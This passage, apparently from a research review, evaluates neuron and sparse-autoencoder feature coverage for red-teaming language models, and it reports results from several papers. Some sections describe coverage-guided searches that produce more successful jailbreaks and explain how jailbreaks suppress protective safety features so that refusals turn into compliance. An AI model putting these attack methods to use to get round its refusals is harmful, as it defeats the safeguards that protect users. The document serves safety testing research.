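RACC did better at measuring the range of subjects in a suite. In suites of 100 prompts, its average coverage was 21 percent higher with five categories of harm than with two, and 52 percent higher with ten. The neuron measures hardly changed. Because the suites were all the same size, the increase shows that RACC tracks variety in the prompts, but the number of harmful answers remains unknown.

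The calibration set limits which subjects the measure can distinguish. When Wei and colleagues calibrated it on two categories and tested it on two others, coverage was only 25 percent lower than for a suite from the calibration categories. A suite could therefore score three quarters as high as that one without containing any prompts from the categories the tester wanted to cover.

### Do jailbreaks raise coverage because they work?

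Several of these studies start with known attack prompts and show that they raise coverage. A tester needs to infer the reverse, that a rise in coverage means a higher chance of failure. That inference depends on how often prompts that cause no failure also raise coverage.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 prompts, of which 50 produce harmful answers, and 40 of those 50 raise coverage. If 380 of the other 950 also raise coverage, then 40 of the 420 coverage-raising prompts produce harmful answers. That is 9.5 percent, nearly twice the 5 percent expected from picking at random. But if 760 of the other 950 raise coverage, the figure is 40 out of 800, or 5 percent, and choosing prompts that raise coverage is no better than picking at random. In both cases, 80 percent of the prompts that produce harmful answers raise coverage.

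Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, provide a useful comparison because they kept the size of the suite fixed. They started with 1,500 ordinary questions and replaced 500 of them with paraphrases of other questions in the suite, with plainly harmful requests, or with jailbreak versions of harmful requests. The table shows the change in neuron coverage, measured at the last token of each prompt in the attention part of each layer, which combines information from different tokens:

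| Model | Safety training | Paraphrases | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | No | −2.2% | −0.2% | +5.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Yes | −4.9% | +4.0% | +14.5% |
| Pythia-12B | No | −5.1% | −1.1% | +18.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | Yes | −4.0% | −3.1% | +5.2% |

Jailbreaks raised coverage in all four models, so suite size can't explain the increase. But two of the models had no safety training, so they had no trained refusals for a jailbreak to get around. One of them, Pythia-12B, had the largest increase. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unusual templates and instructions in the attacks may be responsible. If so, a failed jailbreak written in the same unusual style would probably raise coverage about as much as a successful one.

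The effect also depends on where the tester measures coverage. It mostly disappears in the part of each layer that processes each token separately, where replacing ordinary questions with jailbreaks changed neuron coverage by between −1.9 and +1.1 percent.

Ren and colleagues tested more directly whether errors themselves raise coverage. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made small changes to them. Some changes made the model answer incorrectly, while similar changes did not. In one example, changing "How" to "Htow" made no difference, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" changed the answer. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of an error from the effect of an unusual spelling.

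Nearly all of the added coverage came from altering the text, whether or not the alteration caused an error. Across several neuron measures and types of model, altered texts that caused errors added only about 0.3 percentage points more coverage than those that didn't. One measure counts neurons that exceed their highest value on the training data. In models of the type that includes GPT-2 and Llama, it rose by 22.6 points with texts that caused errors and 21.8 points with those that didn't. Repeated sampling showed that the difference was consistent for many of the measures, but it is too small to help a tester recognise a failure.

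The same study found that neuron coverage is a better measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared a set of different texts with sets made by repeatedly making slight changes to a few texts. Coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 classification settings, and it correctly ranked sets by their balance of categories in 30 of 33 settings. Variety can help a tester when different subjects lead to different failures, but that has to be shown for the model being tested.

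These experiments concern neurons and mostly ordinary classification mistakes, so SAE features could do better on harmful behaviour. This would be fairly simple to test using pairs of jailbreak prompts with the same style and length, where one succeeds and the other fails. The tester would compare how many new safety features each prompt activates. If the numbers were about equal, coverage could still help testers choose varied prompts, but not identify which ones are likely to succeed.

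### Choosing prompts by coverage

A tester with too many prompts could run the ones that add the most coverage first. Wei and colleagues tried this on pools in which half the prompts were paraphrases or harmless questions and the other half were useful harmful prompts. They grouped the prompts into batches and ranked the batches by how much coverage each would add to a fixed base suite. The score is the share of useful prompts after selecting half of the batches:

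| Dataset | Six RACC criteria combined | Neuron measures |
|---|---|---|
| SorryBench | 70.0% | 25.3% |
| ORBench | 67.1% | 37.6% |

The paper doesn't compare these results with a random order, which should score about 50 percent. RACC beats chance by 17 to 20 points, but much of its lead over the neuron measures comes from those measures doing worse than chance. A prompt counts as "useful" here if it is harmful and not a paraphrase, so the experiment shows that RACC can pick such prompts out of a mixed pool, but not that they get the model to behave harmfully.

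Zhou and colleagues tested a similar idea by using a cut-off on the coverage that a prompt adds to distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary questions. On a set of 500 jailbreaks and 500 paraphrases of ordinary questions, the cut-off classified 84 to 91 percent of prompts correctly, depending on the model. This would be useful for sorting mixed user traffic, but a red-teaming suite consists mostly of attacks, so its tester needs to know which attacks will work.

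In the published experiment closest to a direct test, Wei and colleagues ranked a pool of attack prompts from SorryBench, about 70 percent of which had failed. They again selected batches by the coverage each added, then counted the successful attacks and the categories of harm those attacks reached. After half the batches, the combined RACC criteria had selected an average of 110 successful attacks and reached 37 of the 44 categories, compared with 89 attacks and 33 categories for the neuron measures.

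This experiment uses coverage to choose prompts and then counts successful attacks, as a test of this question should. The result is encouraging, but it varied between models. On Llama-2, the three criteria based on combinations of directions yielded 74 successful attacks, hardly more than the 72 found with neurons. The experiment again had no random order for comparison.

Each batch contained prompts from only one category, so a tester could have reached all 44 categories by taking one batch from each in turn. That method needs no access to the model's activations and would probably reach them all sooner than choosing batches by feature coverage. Coverage is only worth using if it works better than this, perhaps by finding different kinds of failure within a category. A count of categories can't measure this, because a category such as fraud may contain many distinct behaviours.

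### Generating prompts by coverage

Coverage can also guide the search for new attacks. In a preliminary experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 five jailbreak prompts and asked it for ten rewrites of each. They kept the rewrite that raised neuron coverage the most as the starting point for the next round, and repeated this for five rounds. A comparison run chose its next starting points at random. Each method produced 250 prompts for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with these numbers of successful attacks:

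| Round | Guided by coverage | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 11 | 2 |
| 3 | 19 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 |
| 5 | 32 | 12 |

The paper doesn't make clear whether these counts are cumulative or per round. Either way, the guided search found nearly three times as many successful attacks with the same number of prompts, the largest benefit reported in any of these studies.

If both methods began with the same five prompts, the first-round lead of 6 to 2 was probably luck, because coverage hadn't yet influenced any choice when GPT-4 wrote the first rewrites. A lucky lead can carry into later rounds, because later prompts are rewrites of earlier ones. With only five starting prompts and one model, a few good rewrites could account for much of the final difference. The experiment also counted successful prompts, many of which may have produced the same harmful behaviour in different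 words.

Ren and colleagues ran a much larger search, though for classification errors instead of harmful answers. They started with 1,000 texts and altered them at random to produce 10,000 new ones. In the guided versions, an altered text that raised coverage became a starting point for further changes. The three measures they used were basic neuron coverage, neurons outside the range seen in training, and neurons above the top of that range:

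| Guidance | Texts that caused errors, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Basic neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Neurons outside the training range | 1,815 |
| Neurons above the training range | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Basic neuron coverage made almost no difference to the error rate, but using all three measures raised it by 4.56 percentage points, or 29 percent more errors from the same number of texts. This seems to conflict with the finding that errors add hardly any coverage of their own. Ren and colleagues suggest that a weak signal can build up over a search, since each text that raises coverage becomes the source of many others. Coverage might therefore be useful for guiding test generation even if a suite's final coverage poorly predicts its failures.

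The guided search also took longer. Computing all three measures took about 265 seconds for the classification tasks and about 7,700 seconds for translation and summarisation. At its original success rate, random alteration would have needed about 2,870 more texts to find as many classification errors. If a tester could produce and run those texts in 265 seconds, the guided search would have no advantage.

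An SAE may make guidance cheaper for large models, because it adds little to the cost of running the model, and red-teaming also requires a judge to read every answer. If guidance added 5 percent to the total cost of each prompt, it would find more distinct failures per dollar as long as it found over 5 percent more per prompt. The gains in both search experiments were well above that, so a trial with SAE features would be worth running.

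## Why can harmful behaviour escape tests that activate every feature?

Suppose a tester has a perfect dictionary, in which every feature stands for exactly one concept, every label is right and no concept is missing. The test suite activates every target feature, and the model answers every prompt safely. The model could still behave harmfully in use, because coverage records only whether each feature was active at least once. It doesn't record how strongly each feature was active, which others were active alongside it, which features should have been active but weren't, or what the model then wrote.

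### Combinations of features

A model might answer adults' questions about medicines safely and chat safely with children, but give a dangerous answer when a child asks about a medicine. One prompt about medicines and another from a child cover the "medicine" and "child" features without testing them together.

With 1,000 target features, there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. If each prompt activates 20 target features, 50 prompts could cover every feature. But each prompt activates only 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so those 50 prompts cover 9,500 pairs, or 1.9 percent of the pairs. Even 2,000 prompts cover at most 380,000 pairs, or 76 percent. If each prompt activated 20 features at random, 2,000 prompts would cover only about 53 percent, because many pairs would repeat.

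If a sparse autoencoder has 1,000 features and each prompt activates 20 of them, covering every pair takes at least 2,650 prompts. Each feature has to be active alongside 999 others, at most 19 per prompt, so it has to appear in at least 53 prompts. Covering every group of three features would take at least 146,000 prompts.

Software engineers have a similar problem with programs that have many settings. In combinatorial testing, they choose a small set of tests in which every pair of settings takes every combination of values. Four tests are enough for three on/off settings, which have eight combinations in total:

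| Test | Dark mode | Offline | Guest account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

A small set of software tests can cover all four combinations of on and off for every pair of settings. The number of tests needed grows slowly as settings are added, and 14 well-chosen tests are enough for 1,000 settings. Pairs of features can't be covered with so few tests, because a prompt activates only a small share of the features, while an engineer can switch on half the settings in one test.

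The guarantee also depends on how the tester divides the input, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for models that answer questions about images. Suppose there are 20 ways to alter an image and 20 to alter a question, each set made up of five types of change at four levels of severity. Testing every altered image with every altered question takes 400 tests. If the tester treats type and severity as separate factors, 25 tests can cover every pair of values, but they leave out most of the 400 combinations. Similarly, a tester who uses broad features has fewer pairs to cover but gets a weaker guarantee.

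*Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018) applied the idea to neurons. Each pair has four possible states: both on, both off, or either one on alone. One score is the share of these states that the suite produces, and a stricter score is the share of pairs for which it produces all four. The 50-prompt suite above would score 74.5 percent on the first and 0 on the second. The first score is high because almost every feature is off on almost every prompt, so states that include an inactive feature are easy to cover. For sparse features, the share of pairs that are active together is more informative. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* proposed adding a neuron from the next layer to each pair, so that the tests also cover each neuron's separate effect on what follows.

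Recording which pairs of features have occurred together takes little memory. A full dictionary of 65,536 features has about 2.1 billion pairs, which take 268 megabytes at one bit each. Most of the effort goes into finding prompts for the missing pairs and judging the model's answers. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, warns that the neuron version can take a lot of resources for large models. Many pairs of features may also never occur together in sensible text. A tester could count only pairs that occur in an anchor set, but that would exclude strange combinations that nobody has thought to test.

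FAC also does not account for combinations of features. Li and colleagues use an approximation in their mathematical analysis that treats features as independent. If two features each occur in 10 percent of texts, the approximation gives the same result whether they always occur together or never do.

### Do the effects of features add up?

Pairs matter most when two features together have an effect that neither has alone. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 1 percent of the time when neither feature is active, 2 percent when only the first is active and 3 percent when only the second is. If the effects added, the rate with both active would be 4 percent. If the true rate is 40 percent, testing each feature alone would miss most of the danger.

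In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested whether effects add up in this way. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, removed different subsets of them from the activation vector and measured how the model's output changed. They used 256 subsets to estimate the effects and 128 others to test the predictions. Across three models and six tasks, predictions made by adding up the effects of single features had an average rank correlation of 0.978 with the measured changes. Including the effects of pairs raised the average to 0.996 and improved the ranking in all 18 settings.

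Including pairs of features made a larger difference when the researchers added combinations of 16 feature directions to Llama 3.1 8B and measured its response to 1,400 exam questions. The rank correlation rose from 0.587 with single effects alone to 0.779 with pairs included, but 39 percent of the variation remained unexplained, down from 64 percent.

The main tasks included copying text and making verbs agree with their subjects, and none of them concerned safety. Removing features that a prompt has activated is probably closer to ordinary use than adding directions artificially, so single features may explain most of what happens on a typical prompt. But red-teamers look for rare exceptions, which a high average correlation can hide.

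### Protective features that stay off

Some failures occur because a protective feature isn't active. Suppose a feature helps the model recognise requests it should refuse. One blunt request activates it, and the tester marks the feature as covered. If a jailbreak version of the request doesn't activate the feature and the model complies, coverage is still 100 percent.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, published in February 2026, measured how feature values on the words of a harmful request change when the request is placed inside a jailbreak prompt. The researchers ranked features by how large and consistent the change was. In Llama 3.1 8B, all of the top 25 features had lower values under jailbreaks, and only six fired at all. The feature for legal limits on speech fell from 11.9 to 2.7.

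The ranking could also have picked features that rose, so the selection method didn't guarantee this result. However, the SAE uses TopK, so a feature can drop to zero just because others at the same token became stronger. Shifting the selected features back towards their values on the plain requests gives better evidence that they matter. This raised Llama's safety score on jailbreaks from 67.5 to 74.1 out of 100 without lowering any of three measures of usefulness by more than 10 points. Across the four models tested, strong protection often required changing tens to hundreds of features.

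In October 2026, Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, described a way to find suppressed safety features. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of one part of a layer from its input. About 99 percent of the features were inactive on any given prompt. Some are inactive because nothing in the prompt calls for them. Others respond to the prompt, but other active features hold them down. Two measurements help to distinguish these cases:

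```
drive(f)        =  e_f · r
suppression(f)  =  sum of |w_s| · a_s over the active features s that inhibit f
```

Here *r* is the model's average activation vector for the prompt and *e_f* is the direction feature *f* responds to. For each inhibiting feature *s*, *a_s* is its average activation and *w_s* is the strength of its effect on *f*. If two inhibiting features have activations of 10 and 4 and weights of −0.3 and −0.5, the suppression is 3 + 2 = 5.

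Swain and Dutta standardised both measurements and multiplied them by a third measurement, the share of refusals that became harmful compliance when they set the feature to zero. They tested 50 candidate features in each of five models. Between 78 and 100 percent of the candidates changed at least one refusal, which is a lenient criterion, but the most influential candidate changed 82.5 percent of refusals.

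The researchers then compared refused requests with successful jailbreak versions, using ten features in each of three models. In the jailbreak versions, activation fell for 20 of the 30 features, and suppression rose for 19 of those 20. In Qwen3-8B, activation fell for six of the ten features, including one that dropped from 44.1 to 19.9 while its suppression more than tripled. In another test, they left the prompt unchanged and strengthened a feature's suppressors eightfold. This turned 29 percent of refusals into compliance, compared with 5 percent when they strengthened random features from the same layers.

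Monitoring any single feature is not enough, though. Restoring one suppressed feature rarely brought the refusal back. The most influential feature in Gemma-3-4B-IT rose by 16 percent under jailbreaks, so a feature can be important for refusals even if jailbreaks don't suppress it.

A tester can't detect these failures just by recording which features are off, since nearly all of them are off on any prompt. The tester needs a reason to expect a particular feature to be active, such as its value on a plain version of the same request. The tester also needs to compare values, because a feature that falls from 44.1 to 19.9 still counts as active at a threshold of 0.

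### Different prompts with the same features

Two prompts can activate the same features and get different answers. For example, one parent asks for a safe dose of a medicine for a child who weighs 10 kilograms, and another asks about a child who weighs 40. Both prompts may activate the same features for medicines, doses and children, but the model may answer only one correctly.

Li and colleagues give a formal version of this problem for training data. They want generated texts to resemble real texts for a task, and they split the difference between the two into a part that features capture and a residual term:

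```
residual  =  average over z of KL( P(x|z) ‖ Q(x|z) )
```

Here *z* is a pattern of feature activations. *P(x|z)* is the probability of text *x* among real texts with that pattern, and *Q(x|z)* is its probability among generated texts with that pattern. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the two distributions are identical. Suppose half the real questions with a certain pattern are about light children and half about heavy ones, while the generated questions with that pattern are split 90 to 10. The residual for this pattern is 0.51, even if the two sets activate every feature equally often. If the generated set has no questions about heavy children, the residual is infinite.

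Li and colleagues note that the residual can be large even when the features match closely, because many texts can produce the same activations. They try to reduce the residual by showing the generator real passages that activate the feature, but their method doesn't optimise it directly.

A feature's effect can also depend on the prompt. In a small experiment in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the researchers suppressed each pair from a set of three features. Most of the model's recipes and tyre instructions stayed readable, but suppressing any pair broke its explanation of an engine. Even with an accurate label for when a feature activates, we may therefore know little about how it affects the answer.

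Testing each feature with more prompts would help. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) measures both the share of features that at least one prompt activates and the share that more than 20 prompts activate. Its researchers exclude features with fewer than 20 activating prompts because so few prompts provide too little evidence about what a feature represents. Twenty prompts would still be a modest number for safety testing. If a model answers 20 randomly chosen prompts for a feature safely, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate for such prompts is still 14 percent.

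### Strength, chance and the model's own output

A model may refuse a request when the harmful topic is obvious but answer when it is faint. A simple count doesn't distinguish the two prompts if the topic's feature activates above the threshold in both. Using ranges of activation values, like those Wei and colleagues used, would separate them, but ten ranges per feature would turn 1,000 test targets into 10,000.

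Harmful behaviour can also escape by chance. Chat models usually choose each token at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can get different answers even though it activates the same features. This happened in the repeated runs of the logic problem that Bohacek and colleagues wrote. If a prompt gets a harmful answer 1 percent of the time, a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Repeating a prompt doesn't raise prompt coverage, so a tester who uses every run to raise coverage will miss most rare answers.

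Some behaviour appears only after the model has started to write. An AI agent may begin a task normally, then take a harmful shortcut after an error message twenty steps later. A chatbot may challenge a user's delusion at first but support it after a long conversation. A suite of single prompts could activate the features for error messages, shortcuts and delusions without reaching either situation.

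Running the SAE on the model's output would capture some of this behaviour, but the coverage figure would mean something different. If a feature for weapon instructions is active while the model is answering, the model may be giving those instructions or explaining why it won't help. A safe model might never activate some of these features in its answers, so 100 percent would be the wrong target. Output coverage would also vary between runs of the same suite.

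### Which repairs have researchers tried?

The table lists possible fixes and the minimum number of prompts each would need for 1,000 features, if every prompt activates 20 of them. Real test suites would need more, because features repeat across prompts.

| Repair | Fewest prompts | What researchers have tried |
|---|---|---|
| None: activate each feature once | 50 | SAE features, in several studies |
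| Cover ten value ranges per feature | 500 | Wei and colleagues, with 64 safety directions |
| Use 20 prompts per feature | 1,000 | SAE features, to decide which ones have enough evidence for steering |
| Cover every pair | 2,650 | Neurons, safety directions, and SAE features to find gaps in MMLU |
| Record protective features that weaken | 100, with two versions of each request | SAE and transcoder features, but not as a coverage score |
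| Read output tokens | 50 | SAE features, on Chatbot Arena conversations |

Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these repairs makes SAE coverage better at finding harmful behaviour. Recording when protective features weaken looks the most promising, because the measurements already connect these features to refusals. It also needs relatively few prompts, since the tester can compare two versions of the same request instead of searching for hundreds of thousands of combinations.

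*M³-Test* judges a test suite by the failures it exposes when requests that the model handles correctly are altered. A safety trial could apply this approach to requests that the model refuses, using suites of the same size to check whether tracking weakened features exposes more harmful answers than counting active features.

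## How reliable is the feature dictionary as a measuring instrument?

Two testers who ran the same suite on the same model with different, equally well-made SAEs would probably find similar broad gaps, but they would be much less likely to report the same coverage percentage or the same list of missing features. Agreeing on pooling and thresholds would remove only part of the difference, because an SAE's size, sparsity, training data and random starting values affect which features it learns.

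### Concepts missing from the dictionary

If a dictionary has no feature for nerve agents, leaving them out of a test suite doesn't lower its coverage score, and including them raises it little. A dictionary with large gaps can therefore make a suite look more thorough than it is.

Nobody has a full list of the concepts in a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activation vectors whose components were known. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each vector from about 20 of them. The most common directions appeared in about 6 percent of vectors and the rarest in about three in a million. Each SAE had 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time, so in principle it could learn every direction.

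TopK found 43 percent of the directions, while the other three SAE designs, including JumpReLU, found only 7 to 9 percent. All four still explained about 71 percent of the variance in the vectors, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a complete dictionary. Nearly all the directions the SAEs found were common ones. When every direction was equally common, TopK found 99.9 percent.

These percentages don't apply to real models, partly because the artificial directions occurred independently of each other and real concepts don't. Real dictionaries probably do share the bias towards common concepts, because SAE training minimises an average error, and a concept that appears in three vectors out of a million hardly affects that average. A dictionary is therefore most likely to miss rare subjects, including dangerous ones.

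Bohacek and colleagues point out that their method also can't detect a gap for a concept the model itself doesn't represent. A model trained before a new street drug appeared would have no feature for it, but could still give dangerous advice about it.

### One concept split into many features

A larger dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports separate features for capital and lowercase L at the start of a word.

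Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for weapons, while a larger one has ten, for guns, knives, explosives and seven other kinds of weapon. A test suite has three prompts, about guns, knives and explosives. The suite covers 1 of 1 weapon features (100 percent) with the small dictionary and 3 of 10 (30 percent) with the larger one. Both figures are correct, since the suite tests weapons but leaves out seven kinds.

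Splitting can also change which of two suites scores higher. Call the suite above A, and suppose suite B has one prompt about guns and one about fraud. Both dictionaries have a single fraud feature:

| Suite | Small dictionary (2 features) | Larger dictionary (11 features) |
|---|---|---|
| A: guns, knives, explosives | 1/2 = 50% | 3/11 = 27% |
| B: guns, fraud | 2/2 = 100% | 2/11 = 18% |

Suite A overtakes suite B because every feature counts equally. Weapons features make up half of the small dictionary and ten elevenths of the larger one, so the larger dictionary gives weapons ten times the weight of fraud, although nobody decided that weapons matter that much more. Real SAEs also differ in how many features they have for a subject, as Weng and colleagues found with safety features.

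A tester can reduce the problem by computing coverage for each subject separately and then averaging across subjects. With the larger dictionary, suite A then scores 30 percent for weapons and 0 for fraud, an average of 15 percent. Suite B scores 10 and 100 percent, an average of 55, and is ahead again. But the tester has to choose the subjects by hand, and part of the appeal of using features was avoiding that step.

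### General features that stay off

A general feature can stay off when a narrower one is active, even though the text fits both. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. Their main example is a feature for Gemma 2 2B that activates on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which has its own feature.

This happens because SAEs are trained to activate few features at a time. The word "short" begins with S, so an accurate description would need both the "short" feature and the "starts with S" feature. But the sparsity penalty is lower when one combined feature is active instead of two, so the SAE mixes the "starts with S" direction into the "short" feature and leaves the general feature off. In a TopK SAE, which limits the number of active features, combining the two leaves room for another.

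The researchers checked that the "short" feature carried this information. Turning it off made the model much less likely to name S as the first letter, but this effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

Absorption creates false gaps in a coverage count. Suppose a dictionary has features for poisons and for cyanide, and the cyanide feature has absorbed the general one, so that the poisons feature doesn't activate on text about cyanide. The poisons feature would then count as uncovered even if the suite had twenty prompts about cyanide. A language model asked for a prompt about poisons might well choose cyanide as the obvious example, which would leave the gap in place.

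Feature absorption can also mislead a tester who tracks protective features. If a general feature for dangerous requests is inactive, a jailbreak may have suppressed it, or a narrower feature may be carrying the same information. Chanin and colleagues studied spelling, so their results don't show how often absorption affects safety features.

### Features that change with the random seed

SAE training starts from random values, which a number called the seed determines. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.)

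Even with nine SAEs for the small model Pythia 160M, about 35 percent of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others. Features that several SAEs shared were easier to interpret on average, but some unshared ones also had accurate labels, including one that activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So a single training run misses some meaningful features that another run would find.

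In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an older model. About 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. These unstable features were active less often and responded more to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them also harmed the model's predictions less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

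The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data often reached nearly the same reconstruction quality, but they did not learn the same features. In one case, the closest match for a feature about cancer and other medical topics was a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

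| Source | Model | What differed | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 features | Seed | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,072 features | Seed | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features | Seed | About 75% on average |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 50 or 500 million tokens | 47% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK (a variant of TopK) | 50 or 500 million tokens | 29% |
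| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 5 or 500 million tokens | 2% |

The figure for GPT-2 is higher partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, which is an easier test. Dictionary size probably also contributes, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger dictionaries. Both groups found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones, but on GPT-2 the ReLU versions explained less of the variance.

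No published study appears to have measured the same test suite's coverage with SAEs that differ only in their random seed. A rough calculation suggests that the coverage percentage could vary less between SAEs than the features themselves do. If two testers' target features are random samples from a large pool, and the suite activates 80 percent of that pool, the difference between their coverage figures would have a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points with 1,000 target features each. With 50 each, it would be 8 points. Real features aren't independent samples, so the true differences could be larger or smaller.

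The lists of missing features would differ much more. If one tester found 200 missing features and the dictionaries shared 30 percent of their features, about 60 of the 200 would have a counterpart in the other dictionary. The number could be lower, because rarely active features are less likely to reappear in another dictionary and more likely to be missing from a test suite.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features, as a group, occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, but each SAE divides that region differently. These features are therefore not just noise. The researchers also pooled features from several runs, kept the ones that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary, which explained about as much variance as an ordinary one. Counting coverage with such a dictionary would probably make two testers' results more alike, but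 selecting features this way could also remove those for rare harms.

### Features that don't activate on similar text

A feature with a clear label may activate on only some of the texts that fit the label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this without using labels. They showed a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and had it write ten similar ones. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new passages that also activated it.

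For Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries of about 65,000 features had an average sensitivity of 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.85 to 0.87 for dictionaries of about a million. In one of the largest dictionaries, 1,347 of the features tested were highly interpretable. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

Poor writing doesn't seem to be why some passages failed to activate a feature. In a blind comparison, people rated 79 percent of these passages as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of the passages that did activate the feature.

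A feature with low sensitivity can be counted as uncovered even when the suite tests its subject. If a feature activates on 20 percent of relevant prompts, it has a 33 percent chance of activating on none of five such prompts. If it activates on 90 percent, the chance is 1 in 100,000.

Average sensitivity may well be lower among the features that matter most to a tester. Tian and colleagues excluded features that had fewer than 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens or that often failed to activate on shortened passages. These rules removed 51 percent of features from the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79 percent from the million-feature ones. Many of the rare features that a large suite misses would have been excluded. A tester with an anchor set can run the same check on a missing feature, using the anchor texts that activate it, before writing prompts for it.

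### Comparison with partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues also tested how much an SAE's apparent quality depends on learning its features. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while keeping some parts at or near their random starting values. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction. A language model using the feature labels to predict which passages would activate each feature was right 88 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent when the labels came from a fully trained SAE. Partly random SAEs also scored close to fully trained ones on detecting a concept from a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and on changing one fact without changing others (0.73 against 0.72).

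This version is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to a random one can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real concept, and training could still change the encoder.

A coverage count uses only the encoder, so the version with a random encoder is more relevant. Only about 30 percent of its features had labels that were more than 70 percent accurate, which suggests that training the encoder helps. But when the researchers picked the best single feature for each concept, it detected the concept with 65 percent accuracy, compared with 70 percent for the fully trained SAE and 50 percent for guessing. Among tens of thousands of features, some will track a concept by chance.

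Nobody appears to have used a random encoder as a control for coverage. If a random encoder ranked test suites in the same order as a trained SAE, the ranking would probably reflect general variety in the activations much more than the concepts the SAE learned.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. The GPT-2 experiments suggest that comparing features across seeds is a better check than scoring their labels. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Many features still got high label scores, but few reappeared with a different seed.

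### Discovering concepts and measuring known ones

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, link the decision to two large evaluations. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, and found that using SAE features was no better than using the model's activations directly. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that prompting a language model worked better than using SAE features, both for detecting a concept in a text and for getting a model to write about it.

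Peng and colleagues reply that in all these tasks, the researcher names the concept in advance. They argue that SAEs are most useful when nobody knows which concepts to look for, because an SAE, unlike a classifier, produces a list of candidates. They also mention newer, more positive results on known concepts.

Testers can use feature coverage to discover gaps they weren't looking for and to detect concepts they already know. Noticing that MMLU has no questions on the Cuban Missile Crisis is a discovery, and a person can confirm it without the SAE. Reporting that a test suite covers 80 percent of fraud features requires detecting a known concept, and methods simpler than SAEs have often done that better. A tester who already has a list of harms could ask a language model which prompts address each one, and use the SAE to look for harms that aren't on the list.

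### Is agreement on themes enough for a percentage?

Some features seem to be common to many dictionaries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that larger SAEs find a growing share of the same basic features, starting with the most common. About 70 percent of the features in the study's 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. A broad feature lost through splitting sometimes returned at the largest sizes. In one such case, the loss disappeared when the researchers allowed more active features in the smaller SAEs, so better settings might prevent some splitting and absorption. However, common features were again the most likely to persist, and the study used models that turn a whole text into one vector, not the layers of a chat model.

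Bohacek and colleagues checked their results by analysing the benchmarks with a Llama SAE and again with a Gemma model and SAE. The two sets of scores had similar distributions, and the best and worst features had similar themes. For instance, they paired the Llama feature "Explaining time requirements and duration" with the Gemma feature "Dates and numeric sequences". They describe this agreement as qualitative and say it doesn't hold feature by feature.

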